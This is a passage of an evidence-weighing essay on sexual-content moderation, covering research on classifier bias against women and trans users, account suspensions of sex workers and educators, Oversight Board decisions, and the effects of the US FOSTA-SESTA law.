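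Surveys can reveal harm that both software and user reports miss. In a 2021 internal survey cited in the essay, 13% of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances in the previous seven days. Many of these advances may have come from classmates and not been crimes. Testimony in the Lieff Cabraser brief suggests that only 1% of people who had a bad experience on Instagram finished reporting it, so a count of reports would miss nearly all such experiences.

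### Marginalised users as victims

The groups that complain most about wrongful removals also need protection from abuse. A gay teenager who can't talk about sex at home may look for advice or company from strangers online, some of whom may be dangerous. If a blackmailer gets a nude picture from a boy who hasn't come out, a threat to send it to his family is also a threat to out him, so he may find it harder to ask his parents for help than a straight classmate would.

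Poor reporting by a platform can leave such victims worse off. NCMEC named 12 companies, including Grindr, a dating app for gay, bisexual, trans and queer people, because more than half of their reports in 2025 contained too little information to show where the offence happened. NCMEC can't refer these reports to a particular local police force. Grindr's reports improved significantly in early 2026, which should help any minors whom adults exploit through the app.

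Some marginalised groups also appear to want stricter moderation of other people's posts. Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count?*, analysed ratings by 16,221 people in the United States of more than 100,000 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Each comment had about five ratings, so they could compare how different groups judged the same text, adjusting for age, education and politics.

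Women wanted a comment removed with a probability of 0.33, compared with 0.30 for men. The probability was 0.33 for lesbian, gay and bisexual participants and 0.31 for others. These gaps are small, at two or three extra removals per hundred comments. Racial differences were larger, with Asian participants asking for removal most often, at 0.39, followed by Black participants at 0.35. The participants were paid workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace, not a representative sample, and the study left out non-binary people because there were too few. It covered only toxic comments, so it can't show what any of these groups think about nudity or sexual solicitation.

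Chen and Lee then simulated teams of 20 moderators drawn from the participants and measured how much of the toxicity each group perceived would be removed. When straight moderators dominated the team, moderation removed about 18% of the toxicity straight users perceived but only 10% of what lesbian, gay and bisexual users perceived. The gap closed only when lesbian, gay and bisexual people made up around 40% of the team, far above their share of the population. Black users got the least protection in most of the simulated teams, including one that matched the US population.

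The simulation leaves out platform rules, appeals and software, so its percentages don't describe any real platform. But if most labellers overlook an insult that gay users recognise immediately, a classifier trained on those labels will probably miss it too. A nudity classifier could also remove a lesbian user's harmless photograph while abusive replies to her other posts stay up. Raising every removal threshold would help keep her photograph up, but it would also leave up more of the abuse.

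## Which lawful users lose posts, reach or accounts?

Wrongful removals may affect some groups much more than others. Many individual complaints from transgender people, sex workers and sex educators are well documented. It is much harder to show that a whole group loses more, because outsiders can see very little of how platforms reach their decisions, as Thach, Mayworm and colleagues point out in *(In)visible moderation* (2024). Researchers have therefore tested software similar to the platforms' own or asked users what they lost.

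### Tests of the software

For The Guardian's *‘There Is No Standard’* (2023), two journalists ran hundreds of photographs through image-analysis tools that Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell to other businesses. The tools that score "raciness", or how sexually suggestive an image is, rated pictures of women as racier than comparable pictures of men. One test photograph, from the US National Cancer Institute, showed how to do a breast examination. Microsoft's tool classed it as sexually explicit with 82% confidence, Amazon's labelled it explicit nudity, and Google's gave it the highest possible raciness score.

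Gianluca Mauro, who co-wrote the article, also posed for a more controlled test. Microsoft's tool gave a raciness score below 22% to a photograph of Mauro bare-chested in long trousers. The score rose to 97% when Mauro put on a bra, and was 99% when the bra was next to Mauro. The body was the same each time, so the bra almost certainly made the difference. A classifier can learn this association if the people who label its training images treat underwear on women as suggestive and bare chests on men as ordinary.

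Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, replied that the company's initial results did not suggest more false positives for women than for men. Readers can't tell from the article whether this is right, because it mostly gives scores for individual photographs that the journalists chose.

In *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) tested three publicly available classifiers on more than 22,000 photographs from two collections, each showing only women or only men. They treated all the photographs as harmless, so every flag counted as a false positive. All three classifiers flagged photographs of women more often than photographs of men. The widest gap was 17.9 percentage points, so one classifier wrongly flagged more than a sixth of the women's photographs in one collection. The same classifier flagged only one of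 11,685 pictures without people.

That collection came from the open web, so it may contain more bikini pictures of women than of men. Such an imbalance would widen the gap even if the classifiers treated the same clothing identically on everyone. However, the researchers found that most of the flagged photographs of women showed ordinary activities such as playing sports or eating. The classifiers flagged few men, and many of those men looked feminine or gender-nonconforming, which could affect drag performers. The classifiers also made more mistakes on people with lighter skin and on younger people.

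Classifiers can also wrongly flag artistic nudes. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (Riccio, Curto and colleagues, 2024) tested three classifiers on such works, counting every artwork as safe. The classifiers wrongly flagged contemporary works from a collection of censored art more often than nudes from WikiArt, an online art encyclopedia. But a higher rate would be expected if platforms had already removed the contemporary works using similar software.

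The evidence on text is newer. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) audited filters that AI developers use to clean training data and "guardrail" models that screen what chatbots receive and write. Four of the seven systems flagged sentences mentioning transgender people 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as sentences mentioning cisgender (non-transgender) people. Llama-Guard, Meta's guardrail, flagged 38.1% of the sentences mentioning transgender people and 21.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. One list of slurs flagged sentences mentioning cisgender people slightly more often, because it contained no vocabulary about trans people.

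These rates look high partly because every sentence in the comparison had already set off at least one of the filters. The sentences also came from the web, where many mentions of trans people may be in pornography. If so, a filter could flag those mentions more often without reacting to the word "transgender". Two students read a sample of 500 sentences and would have kept 91.3% of those that a guardrail flagged. That suggests a lot of over-flagging, but the researchers had chosen many of the sentences because the systems disagreed on them.

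None of these tests used a social platform's own moderation system. Instagram may use better classifiers, set higher thresholds or send doubtful images to human reviewers. The tests make unequal treatment plausible, and the bra experiment shows one way it can arise, but they don't measure how many women or trans people lost posts.

### What people say they lost

In the best survey, *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences* (2021), Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues asked 909 US adults whether a social media site had taken down their content or account in the past year "for reasons you disagreed with". They recruited participants through Prolific, a company that pays people to take surveys, and included extra LGBTQ people, people of colour and political conservatives.

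| Group | Lost content | Lost an account |
|---|---|---|
| Transgender | 46% | 19% |
| Cisgender | 26% | 10% |
| Conservative | 34% | 21% |
| Very conservative | 34% | 14% |
| Politically moderate | 25% | 10% |
| Black | No significant difference from white participants | 16% |
| White | – | 10% |

After adjustment for age, income, education, politics and other characteristics, trans participants still had about three times the odds of losing content and about four times the odds of losing an account, compared with other participants. Lesbian, gay, bisexual and queer participants who were not trans were not significantly more likely to experience these losses. The survey's margin of error does not rule out a moderate difference for them, but the result is a reason not to treat "LGBTQ users" as a single group.

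The researchers did not adjust for how much people post, which could make a big difference. Suppose platforms wrongly remove one post in 1,000, whoever wrote it. Someone who posts 300 times a year has a 26% chance of losing at least one, and someone who posts 600 times has a 45% chance. That difference is almost exactly the gap between cisgender and trans participants. The survey contains no evidence that trans participants posted twice as much, but it can't rule this out.

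The groups also lost different kinds of content, which posting more would not explain. A second, longer survey asked 207 trans, Black or conservative people to describe what platforms had removed. Of the 66 trans participants, 14 (21%) described material that a site had removed as "adult" although it seemed to follow the site's guidelines, compared with eight of the 100 Black participants and two of the 70 conservatives. Facebook removed one trans participant's coming-out post within an hour.

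Conservatives more often described removals of content that broke the rules. The researchers classed the material as clear misinformation in 14 cases and as prohibited nudity in ten. Black participants were more likely than others to have lost posts about racism or racial justice, which have little to do with sexual-content rules.

These judgements about the rules rest on what participants wrote, since the researchers couldn't see the posts or the platforms' records. The four researchers, who decided which removals had been justified, disclose that they are all politically liberal. About 23% of the people who had lost content thought that a volunteer moderator or group administrator had removed it, not the platform. Even so, the survey is fairly good evidence that trans people more often experience removals they consider unfair, but weaker evidence that platforms make more mistakes on their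 posts.

### Creators who answered a call

*The emotional and financial impact of de-platforming on creators at the margins* (Are and Briggs, 2023) reports a survey of people who had lost posts or accounts on Instagram and TikTok. Of the 123 people who took part, only 41 gave full answers. Carolina Are shared the survey with her followers, many of whom were sex workers, artists and activists. XBIZ, a news site for the adult industry, also publicised it. Instagram labelled the survey link "dangerous", which probably put some people off.

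A survey like this can't show that sex workers lose accounts more often than other people. If 1% of sex workers and 1% of accountants lost their accounts, a call for participants on an adult-industry site would still bring in many sex workers and hardly any accountants. People who had suffered badly would also have more reason to respond. Are and Briggs describe their sample as arguably accurate because platforms target sex workers disproportionately, but that is an assumption they would need a comparison group to test.

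The survey is much more useful for understanding how removals affect people. One creator had earned more than 8,000 a month on the subscription site OnlyFans, finding new subscribers through an account that the platform later deleted. With a new account, and often too afraid to advertise, the creator was lucky to make more than 3,000. A photographer whose income fell to almost nothing wrote that they were doing more sex work for less money, though the pandemic had contributed. Other participants lost contact with customers who had already ordered work. Several described the loss as grief, and one had been anxious and depressed since losing an account a month earlier.

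One survey participant did not contest a removal because the post was "technically" against the rules, but complained that there were very few places to promote queer and trans adult media. This complaint concerns the breadth of the rule rather than a mistake in applying it.

*Queering the Audits* (Pranav, Valentine and colleagues, 2026) describes a "community audit" in which sixteen queer people with technical backgrounds met for a 90-minute workshop. Four of them discussed an imagined system that removes sexually explicit images. They worried that the system would reflect its makers' norms about what counts as "explicit", that creators would censor themselves, and that users couldn't tell what had triggered a removal. The researchers acknowledge that their worksheets may have steered the workshop's four groups towards similar answers. The workshop produced sensible questions to put to a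 platform, but it did not inspect any platform's software or decisions and could not measure how often these problems occur.

### Tumblr's ban

On 3 December 2018, the blogging platform Tumblr announced that it would ban sexually explicit content. Many users objected, and *The demise of #NSFW* analyses 238 of their posts as a dispute over what Tumblr was for. The new rule covered even lawful erotic drawings, so a large part of the loss came from the rule itself and not from mistakes in applying it.

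Software probably caused some of the other removals. One trans participant in the survey by Haimson and colleagues lost a shirtless selfie with tape covering the chest, which the participant believed Tumblr allowed. Another lost several videos of cats playing with feathers and napping. Those videos didn't break a pornography ban, so a classifier error is the most likely explanation, although the researchers couldn't check.

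Before the ban, Tumblr's Safe Mode accidentally hid LGBTQ posts. According to PhoneArena's *Tumblr rolls out post filter that accidentally hides LGBTQ+ content, apologizes*, the filter treated whole blogs as explicit, not single posts. If a blog's owner had marked it as adult out of courtesy, the filter hid everything on it. Even a perfect image classifier would not have fixed this, because the filter was designed to act on whole blogs.

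New York City's Commission on Human Rights investigated Tumblr's porn ban and claimed it had disproportionately affected LGBTQ users. Under a settlement described in Engadget's *Tumblr will review its moderation algorithms after a porn ban-related settlement*, Tumblr agreed to have an expert check its algorithms for bias, train its moderators and revise its appeals process. It also agreed to re-examine about 3,000 old cases in which users had won appeals against removals. Tumblr said it had replaced the original algorithm after Automattic bought the company in 2019.

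The settlement does not establish that Tumblr discriminated. Re-examining the 3,000 successful appeals was a good idea because Tumblr had already accepted that those removals were wrong. But if, say, 900 of them involved LGBTQ content, the reviewer would still need to know what share of all permitted posts involved it.

### Suspended accounts

In late 2025, Instagram deleted four linked British accounts with 52,000 followers between them, according to PinkNews' *Instagram slammed for deletion of queer accounts*. The accounts belonged to Sexquisite (a collective of sex-worker artists), its podcast, UK Sex Worker Pride and Cybertease. Sexquisite had spent six years building its audience and used Instagram to sell tickets. The owners said Instagram had rejected their appeals within eight minutes without human review.

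The speed makes a careful review unlikely, though a person may still have looked. It is also unclear why the accounts disappeared, as PinkNews asked Meta for comment but printed no reply. Moderators may have applied the solicitation rule to groups that openly include sex workers, or a system may have linked the four accounts and penalised them together.

Repro Uncensored, a non-profit that records online censorship, counted more than 30 account deletions in one week that November and more than 100 suspensions of queer and creative accounts in April 2026. These counts show that the problem affects more than a few people, but they can't be used to calculate a rate. People have to know about Repro Uncensored to report a suspension to it, so its count can rise just because the organisation has become better known.

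The Advocate's *Instagram censorship crackdown sparks alarm among LGBTQ+ creators* reports Meta's response to some of the April complaints. A spokesperson said that everyone on its platforms was subject to the same rules and called claims of enforcement based on group affiliation "baseless". Meta said that most of the listed accounts were active again and that three had never existed. It acknowledged that some accounts had lost access in error in the past before it quickly reinstated them.

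Three of the listed accounts did not exist, which is a fair reason to check such lists carefully. Most of the others were active again, but this is harder to interpret because an account can return either because the suspension was wrong or because a temporary penalty ended. As Griffin argues, a rule can disadvantage one group even when moderators apply it to everyone in the same way.

Meta also gave different reasons for two of the best-known April cases. It said that Bellesa Boutique, a sex-toy shop with more than 700,000 followers, had broken its solicitation rules more than three times. Without seeing the posts, outsiders can't tell whether the rule was too broad or misapplied. Instagram suspended the queer culture magazine BUTT on 29 April, and Meta cited "account integrity", according to GCN's *Meta faces backlash over increased censorship of LGBTQ+ content* (2026). That label covers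 inauthentic accounts and misleading identities, and the true cause remains unknown, so the BUTT case is poor evidence about nudity classifiers.

### Sex educators

Sex educators have stronger grounds to complain that rules are misapplied, because Meta's nudity standard makes exceptions for art and education. Sam Atalanta's Instagram account, The Vulva Gallery, showed cartoon-like drawings of vulvas to about 730,000 followers. Britain's National Health Service and Planned Parenthood, a US reproductive health organisation, have used the drawings in teaching. The Fuller Project's *These creators help millions of people talk about bodies, sex and sexuality* reports that Instagram nevertheless suspended the account, citing "too much activity" that did not follow its guidelines. Atalanta appealed, but two weeks later had still heard nothing.

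The drawings appear to fit the exceptions, so this was probably over-removal in the strict sense. A classifier may well have mistaken them for pornography, and the article attributes the removal to AI moderation, but the notice doesn't show what detected the posts or whether a person made the decision.

Tiffany Mugo runs HOLAAfrica, a platform about sex and sexuality across Africa. In 2023, she asked its Instagram followers what forms of pleasure they liked. According to Mugo, Instagram permanently closed the page, accusing it of soliciting sex. The question neither offered nor asked for sex, so the moderator or automated system seems to have misread it or followed internal guidance broader than the rule against soliciting sex.

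Leeza Mangaldas, an Indian educator with 1.2 million followers, has had to delete hundreds of posts after Instagram warned that it would otherwise show her account to fewer people. Her flagged material includes anatomical diagrams and vegetables used to represent genitals. Posts that creators delete themselves may not appear in the platform's count of removals, and nobody can appeal to have them restored.

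Meta didn't respond to The Fuller Project, which quotes a 2024 company statement admitting errors but denying that Meta "deliberately and systemically" suppresses any particular voice. Even without deliberate suppression, an educator can lose an account because a classifier was trained on thousands of pornographic images of vulvas and very few educational ones.

### Hostile reporting

Lawful users may sometimes lose accounts because other users report them. Violente Violette, a performer and sex worker who runs a monthly queer cabaret in Paris, told Index on Censorship that Instagram suspends the show's accounts every few weeks (*French LGBTQ+ cabaret faces closure due to Instagram bans*, 2025). Violette blames people who dislike the cabaret and repeatedly report it. Each time, Violette and a lawyer mail a letter to Meta's European headquarters in Ireland, comparing the alleged violations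 with the actual posts. Instagram usually restores the accounts within days of processing the request.

Repeated reports can get a harmless post removed even when each review is fairly accurate. Suppose each review has a 5% chance of wrongly removing the post. If 20 people report it and a different moderator reviews it each time, its chance of staying up falls from 95% after the first review to 36% after the last. A platform can prevent this by recording that a moderator has cleared the post and reopening the case only if someone supplies new information.

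The repeated restorations suggest that many of the suspensions were mistakes. They don't confirm that hostile users caused the suspensions, because Violette can't see who reported the accounts and Meta hasn't published its records. A classifier that wrongly flagged the cabaret's costumes could produce the same pattern. Only three of the 207 people in the longer survey by Haimson and colleagues described mass reporting, but most victims would have no way of knowing.

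Are and Briggs can't supply the missing rate either, because they looked for people who had experienced both negative comments and removals. They did so because Are had seen waves of hostile comments before her own accounts disappeared.

Users' reports may matter more now than when those surveys took place. In 2025, Meta told the Oversight Board that it was relying more on these reports, and less on proactive detection, for many types of violation. This could reduce mistakes by classifiers that scan every post, but it gives hostile users more influence over what moderators see.

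### What the Oversight Board found

The Board's decisions usually give more detail than users' complaints because Meta has to answer the Board's questions. They show that similar losses can have different causes. Software alone removed the breast cancer post, missing an exception that plainly applied. In the case of the US couple's chest-surgery fundraiser, human moderators following overly broad internal guidance made both removals. *Transgender and nonbinary social media users experience disproportionate content removals* (Hindi, 2024) describes research that used public comments on that case to study trans users' experiences. Those commenters had also chosen to take part, so their comments can't show how common such removals are.

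The April 2026 decision about lesbian couples concerned Meta's rule on hateful conduct, not nudity. A Brazilian user had posted nine images on Instagram honouring older women who had lived together as couples for decades but were described by others as "very close friends". Meta removed one image under the rule. The Oversight Board's *Post Honoring Lesbian Relationships* explains that two of the other images contained a Brazilian slur for lesbians, which the user was reclaiming, but the removed image contained no slur.

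Meta's rule allows people to use slurs about themselves or in an empowering way, so even the other two images were acceptable. Meta restored the image after the Board raised the case. Herron-Wheeler (2026), in *Meta's Systematic Failure in Moderating LGBTQ+ Self-Expression*, writes that reviewers reportedly looked at a single image instead of the whole set. The rule was misapplied, but the cause is otherwise unknown because the Board doesn't say whether a person or software made the original decision.

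In a similar case from Argentina, software correctly detected slurs for gay men and trans women in one image from a protest poem, according to the Oversight Board's *Reclaimed Slurs Removal Shows Errors in Instagram Carousel Moderation*. The software sent the image to a moderator, but Meta's review tool didn't show the other seven images, which provided context the moderator needed. The moderator removed the image, and a second reviewer rejected the appeal.

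Meta's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) summarises five more cases that the Board decided in June 2026, all involving slurs in self-referential or positive posts. One concerned a podcast clip in which a trans drag queen used a Greek slur as a self-description. Raising the thresholds of nudity classifiers would not help these users, because their cases concerned slurs.

Several such decisions in a few months suggest a recurring problem, but they don't show how large it is. The lesbian couples case was a "summary decision", which the Board issues only when Meta has already admitted a mistake, so every summary decision involves an error. In September 2024, the Board recommended that Meta publish the results of its accuracy audits on hate speech in a form that allows comparison across languages or regions. By the April 2026 decision, Meta hadn't shared the data even with the Board.

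### Losing reach without losing the post

Demotion is harder to document than removal because the post stays up. In May 2021, a LinkedIn post by Mauro with a picture of two women in tube tops got 29 views in an hour, compared with about 1,000 normally. The same text with a different picture got 849 views. In another test, a picture of two women in underwear got eight views in an hour, while one of two men in underwear got 655. Microsoft's tool had scored the women's picture 96% for raciness and the men's 14%.

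Microsoft owns LinkedIn, so Microsoft's tool is an obvious possible cause. LinkedIn told The Guardian only that it combines automated techniques, human review and members' reports. The gaps are far too large to come from small random differences in who was online, but two pairs of posts are too few to rule out other explanations, such as a feed that quickly stops showing any post whose first few viewers ignore it.

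Kayser-Bril's *Undress or fail* reports an investigation which found that Instagram prioritised photographs of scantily clad men and women. This can be consistent with the LinkedIn tests, because a feed could favour pictures that people tend to look at but demote any whose raciness score passes a threshold. A pole dancer whose pictures scored just above the threshold would then lose viewers, even though a swimwear model just below it would gain them.

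Instagram sometimes tells users that it has limited a post. It told Bec Wood, an Australian photographer of pregnancy and breastfeeding, that some pictures could stay on her profile but would not appear on the page where people discover new accounts. Other users have to guess from falling view counts. When HOLAAfrica posted more conservatively on its new page for six months, its content reached more people. The platform may have demoted its earlier posts, but perhaps more people liked the tamer ones.

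For someone who sells through the platform, lost reach can cost as much as a suspension, but a measure of wrongful removals would not include it. Wood finds all her clients on Instagram and described 2022 as her worst year in business. She has started to cover nipples in her pictures, although she finds this offensive to women, because she fears losing her account over one wrong post.

### A test for disparity

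A test of whether a platform treats a group unfairly has to start with posts that follow the rules, including those the platform left alone, and compare the share each group loses. Removal counts alone are not enough. If trans users lost 600 of every 100,000 posts and other users lost 300, the difference might come from mistakes, from a broad rule, or from trans users posting more of what a reasonable rule prohibits.

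Researchers could do this with volunteers:

1. Recruit, for example, 2,000 trans and 2,000 cisgender users with similar kinds of accounts, without asking first whether they have lost anything.
2. Save their posts as they publish them, and record every removal, restriction and suspension over a year.
3. Have people who don't know what the platform did judge each removed post, and a random sample of the others, against the platform's written rules.
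4. Compare the share of permitted posts that each group lost, allowing for subject matter and the size of each account's audience.

If every volunteer posted 300 times a year, each group would publish 600,000 posts. Suppose almost all of these followed the rules, and the platform wrongly removed 0.02% of the cisgender users' posts and 0.04% of the trans users' posts. Cisgender users would lose about 120 posts and trans users about 240. Chance alone would be unlikely to produce that gap unless a few accounts had most of the removals.

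Researchers could use the same records to measure the effect of a broad rule separately, by counting the lawful posts each group lost when moderators applied the rule correctly. To measure demotion, they would have to run an experiment in which many accounts publish matched pictures in random order, because a post's normal reach varies so much.

Platforms could run parts of this test themselves, and Facebook apparently has. Haimson and colleagues cite a press report that in 2019, Facebook researchers examined a proposed system for disabling Instagram accounts and found that it was 50% more likely to automatically disable Black users' accounts than white users'. According to the report, their superiors stopped the research and later introduced similar rules without testing them for racial bias.

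The EU's public database of moderation decisions is another possible source of evidence. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms, apart from small companies, to send the European Commission a record of each decision to remove or demote a post or suspend an account, with the reason. Each record includes the category of violation and whether software detected the content or made the decision. Researchers can use these records to compare platforms or count how often software acts on sexual content without human involvement.

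Researchers can't use the database of platform restrictions to find out whether trans users lose more posts, reach or accounts than other users. The law prohibits platforms from including personal data, so the records don't identify the author or give the author's gender or occupation. They don't include the post either, so nobody can use them to check whether the decision was right. The database also omits posts that platforms left alone, so it lacks the number of permitted posts needed to calculate an error rate.

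The Act also lets approved researchers request internal data from the largest platforms. This is more promising, because volunteers who have told researchers their gender or occupation could agree to have their moderation records included. Griffin notes that limited access to platform data has held back quantitative research on bias. Without that access, even careful surveys depend on users noticing that they have lost posts, reach or accounts.

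## What did the US law FOSTA-SESTA do to trafficking and to sex workers?

Several platforms closed whole sections or tightened their rules on sexual content after the United States passed an anti-trafficking law in the spring of 2018. The law, usually called FOSTA-SESTA or just FOSTA, combined a House bill, the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA), with a Senate bill, the Stop Enabling Sex Traffickers Act (SESTA). Much of the research on it concerns sex workers, and far less is known about whether it reduced trafficking.

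### The immunity that Congress cut back

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996, protects online services from most liability for what their users post. If someone libels a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the author but generally not Facebook. The protection never covered federal crimes, so the Justice Department could always prosecute website owners for them.

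In 2003, Congress gave survivors of sex trafficking a right to sue. Before FOSTA-SESTA, however, survivors who sued classified-advertising sites lost because courts found the sites immune under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, as the appeals judge Millett (2023) recounts in *Woodhull Freedom Foundation v. United States of America*.

FOSTA made four main changes:

- Survivors can sue an online service if the service's own conduct breaks the federal criminal law on sex trafficking.
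- State prosecutors can charge a service for the same conduct.
- State attorneys general can bring civil suits against anyone who breaks the trafficking law.
- It is a federal crime to run an online service "with the intent to promote or facilitate the prostitution of another person".

The new crime carries up to 10 years in prison. The maximum rises to 25 years if the owner promotes the prostitution of five or more people, or recklessly disregards the fact that the site contributed to sex trafficking.

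The basic offence doesn't require force, fraud, coercion or the involvement of a minor. Prostitution is illegal everywhere in the United States except parts of Nevada, so a site that carries only escort advertisements from consenting adults could still break the law.

### Why a platform might remove both

A platform usually can't tell which escort advertisements involve trafficking, for the same reason that researchers struggle to label them. Banning them all may therefore be cheaper.

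Suppose a classified-advertising company earns $2 million a year from a personals section with a million advertisements. Fifty of them involve trafficking, but the company doesn't know which. Its lawyers estimate a 5% chance each year of a prosecution or lawsuit that would cost $50 million. The expected cost is $2.5 million a year, so closing the section makes financial sense, even though almost all the advertisements are unrelated to trafficking. The owners could also go to prison over a single unlawful advertisement, and the company gains almost nothing from keeping any one lawful advertisement up.

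Better detection of trafficking would help only partly, because FOSTA's new crime also covers prostitution. If the law covered only trafficking, the company might keep the section open once software could find nearly all of it. Under FOSTA, the company would still have reason to remove the other escort advertisements.

Two days after Congress passed FOSTA, Craigslist removed all its personal ads, including those in non-sexual categories, and cited the bill as the reason. It also closed its "therapeutic services" section, and Eric Koszyk, a licensed massage therapist, lost many clients as a result. Reddit banned four forums that sex workers used, according to *440 Sex Workers Cannot Be Wrong* (2024), a study based on a national survey.

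Small organisations had even more reason to worry. One operator complained that the word "facilitate" was "ill-defined". Another group abandoned a tool that would have let sex workers report violent clients.

### Five days in April

Federal authorities seized Backpage, then the largest US site for buying and selling sex, on 6 April 2018, before FOSTA became law on 11 April. Many accounts still blame or credit FOSTA for the site's end. Backpage had become the largest such site after Craigslist closed its "adult" section in 2010 under pressure from 17 state attorneys general.

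The seizure of Backpage didn't depend on FOSTA. Prosecutors charged the site's owners and managers under older laws on racketeering and money laundering. The survey of 440 sex workers nevertheless lists the seizure as an example of how platforms responded to FOSTA.

In *Sex Trafficking* (2021), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded that the law and the seizure came too close together to attribute later changes in the online sex market to either one. Craigslist's decision is easier to attribute to the law, because it came before the seizure and the company gave its reason.

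### The supporters' case

The strongest argument for FOSTA is that survivors deserved a chance in court. Before FOSTA, a girl whose trafficker had advertised her on a website could not win damages from the site, even if she believed its owners had knowingly profited from her abuse. Congress stated in the law that Section 230 was never meant to protect sites that unlawfully promote prostitution or help traffickers advertise, and accused such sites of having "done nothing" to prevent trafficking.

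Supporters also said the law would give investigators tools to pursue websites commonly used for commercial sex, according to Roll Call's *Advocates for sex workers vindicated in Section 230 debate* (2021). In 84% of the federal sex trafficking cases active in 2019 for which the defendants' main method of finding buyers was known, that method was the internet.

The online sex advertising market became less convenient after April 2018. Many sites shut down or moved abroad, mainly to Europe. Buyers and sellers scattered among competitors, none of which became dominant nationally. Advertising sites also filled with spam and scams, possibly because their owners couldn't hire staff as skilled at screening advertisements as Backpage's. A trafficker who has to advertise on six unreliable sites instead of one popular site may find fewer buyers.

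However, sex workers face the same inconvenience, and some buyers moved to other sites. The GAO describes growth in "hobby boards", where buyers review sex workers, and in "sugar dating" sites, which match users for paid relationships. Backpage had grown when Craigslist withdrew, so there was good reason to expect the trade to move again. None of this evidence measures how many people traffickers were exploiting before and after 2018.

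### Few prosecutions under the new law

From 2014 to 2020, the Justice Department brought at least 11 criminal cases against people who controlled sites in this market. Only one included FOSTA's aggravated charge. In a separate case in 2019, prosecutors brought the basic charge, but the judge acquitted the defendant of that count before it reached the jury.

The GAO reported the cases as they stood in early 2021. Some have moved on since then.

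| Case | Charged | Main laws used | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| MyRedbook | 2014 | Racketeering, money laundering | First federal conviction of a site operator for facilitating prostitution |
| Backpage | 2018 | Racketeering, money laundering | Prison sentences for its owners, who appealed |
| Palms | 2019 | FOSTA's basic offence, with other charges | Acquittal by the judge on the FOSTA count |
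| CityXGuide | 2020 | FOSTA's aggravated offence, racketeering, money laundering | Guilty plea and more than eight years in prison |

Prosecutors used FOSTA successfully against Wilhan Martono, the owner of CityXGuide. He ran a network of sites that carried hundreds of thousands of prostitution advertisements, according to the Justice Department's *US v. Wilhan Martono (CityXGuide)* (2021). In August 2021, he pleaded guilty to promoting prostitution in reckless disregard of sex trafficking, and to a racketeering conspiracy. CSE Institute's *CityXGuide Owner Sentenced to Over 8 Years in Prison* (2022) describes this as the first guilty plea under FOSTA.

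After the sentencing, a federal investigator said in a statement published by the Secret Service (2022) that the largest digital marketplace for sex trafficking and prostitution "no longer exists". The conviction removed a major site, but the investigator's claim is hard to reconcile with the GAO's finding that the market had fragmented and had no dominant national platform.

The Backpage case had a more mixed outcome. In April 2024, the judge found the evidence insufficient on many counts, acquitting co-founder Michael Lacey of 50 and two other executives of a combined 28 (Brown, 2024). Lacey later received five years in prison on a remaining conviction, and former executive Scott Spear received ten years, according to the Justice Department's *Three Owners of Notorious Prostitution Website Backpage Sentenced*. Free-speech groups supported their appeals to the Ninth Circuit, the federal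 appeals court for the western states, in *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2025).

Prosecutors told the GAO that they rarely used FOSTA because it was new and couldn't apply to earlier conduct, and because older laws had worked well. They still saw value in its higher maximum sentence and in having another charge if one failed. The GAO's Gretta Goodwin told Filter's *Federal Watchdog* that it might be too early, after three years, to conclude that the law was of little use.

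A low number of prosecutions under FOSTA-SESTA doesn't prove that the law failed, because there are fewer site owners to prosecute when some close their sites out of fear of it. The same fear also led Craigslist to remove advertisements that had nothing to do with sex.

As of March 2021, no court had awarded victims damages or restitution under FOSTA's new criminal section. One person had sued under it, asking for $26 million, and lost. The judge's reasons included judicial immunity, which protects judges from being sued over their decisions, so the case is weak evidence of victims' chances against websites.

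### A central source of evidence

The loss of Backpage also made some police work harder. According to a 2019 FBI document cited by the GAO, the bureau became significantly less able to identify and locate trafficking victims and offenders after the seizure. Investigators knew how Backpage worked, and the company generally answered legal requests. The foreign sites that replaced it may ignore such requests, and asking another government for help can take months or years.

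Suppose police are looking for a missing 16-year-old. In 2017, they might have searched one large site for her photograph and obtained the advertiser's payment records from the company. In 2019, they might have had to search a dozen sites, find her advertisement on one hosted in Europe, and wait for authorities there to request the records. The delay could matter more to her than whether prosecutors eventually convicted the site's owner.

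Closing Backpage caused this loss, but it isn't clear that FOSTA did. Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Warren, Lawmakers Introduce Bill, Send Letter Urging Study* (2024) goes too far in stating that the GAO confirmed the law had "only made it more difficult" to investigate and prosecute trafficking. The FBI linked its difficulties to the seizure of Backpage, which would have happened without FOSTA. The law may have added to them by encouraging other sites to move abroad, but the GAO couldn't separate the two effects.

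Trends in prosecutions don't settle how the law affected trafficking. After April 2018, fewer new federal trafficking cases involved Backpage and more involved other sites, as one would expect. The total number of cases had been falling since 2015, so the later decline can't simply be attributed to the law.

### What sex workers reported

The sex-worker-led group Hacking//Hustling ran one of the first surveys of the law's effects, with 98 participants online and 38 who did street-based work. Its report, *Erased* (2020), describes the survey as participatory research, meaning that members of the community being studied helped to run it. A journal summary by Blunt and Wolf (2020), also titled *Erased*, reports that the vast majority of participants were worse off financially. Participants also found it harder to screen clients and reach other sex workers.

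Closing a website may put sex workers in physical danger by making it harder to screen clients. With a few days' notice, a sex worker can check a client's name against warnings from colleagues and refuse anyone who looks dangerous. Without those tools, someone who needs rent money may have to judge a stranger through a car window. After the government shut MyRedbook in 2014, many of the 44 sex workers surveyed in Sacramento had returned to street work, where they encountered rape, arrest or both. This was four years before FOSTA, so closing a site may cause this harm whatever law the government uses.

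The survey of 440 sex workers is larger and more careful. Researchers designed it with sex-worker organisations, which shared it through their networks in 2023. The first round drew 2,850 responses, many of them fraudulent, so the researchers checked locations and internet addresses and sent individual links in a second round. Participants received $20. Its funders included the Woodhull Freedom Foundation, which had sued to overturn FOSTA.

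Of the 440 participants, 78.2% had lost access to at least one platform, most often social media (32%), dating and hookup sites (24%) and payment services (22%). The question covered losses at any time in their lives and for any reason, including losses before FOSTA or for spam, so 78.2% isn't the share who lost a platform because of the law.

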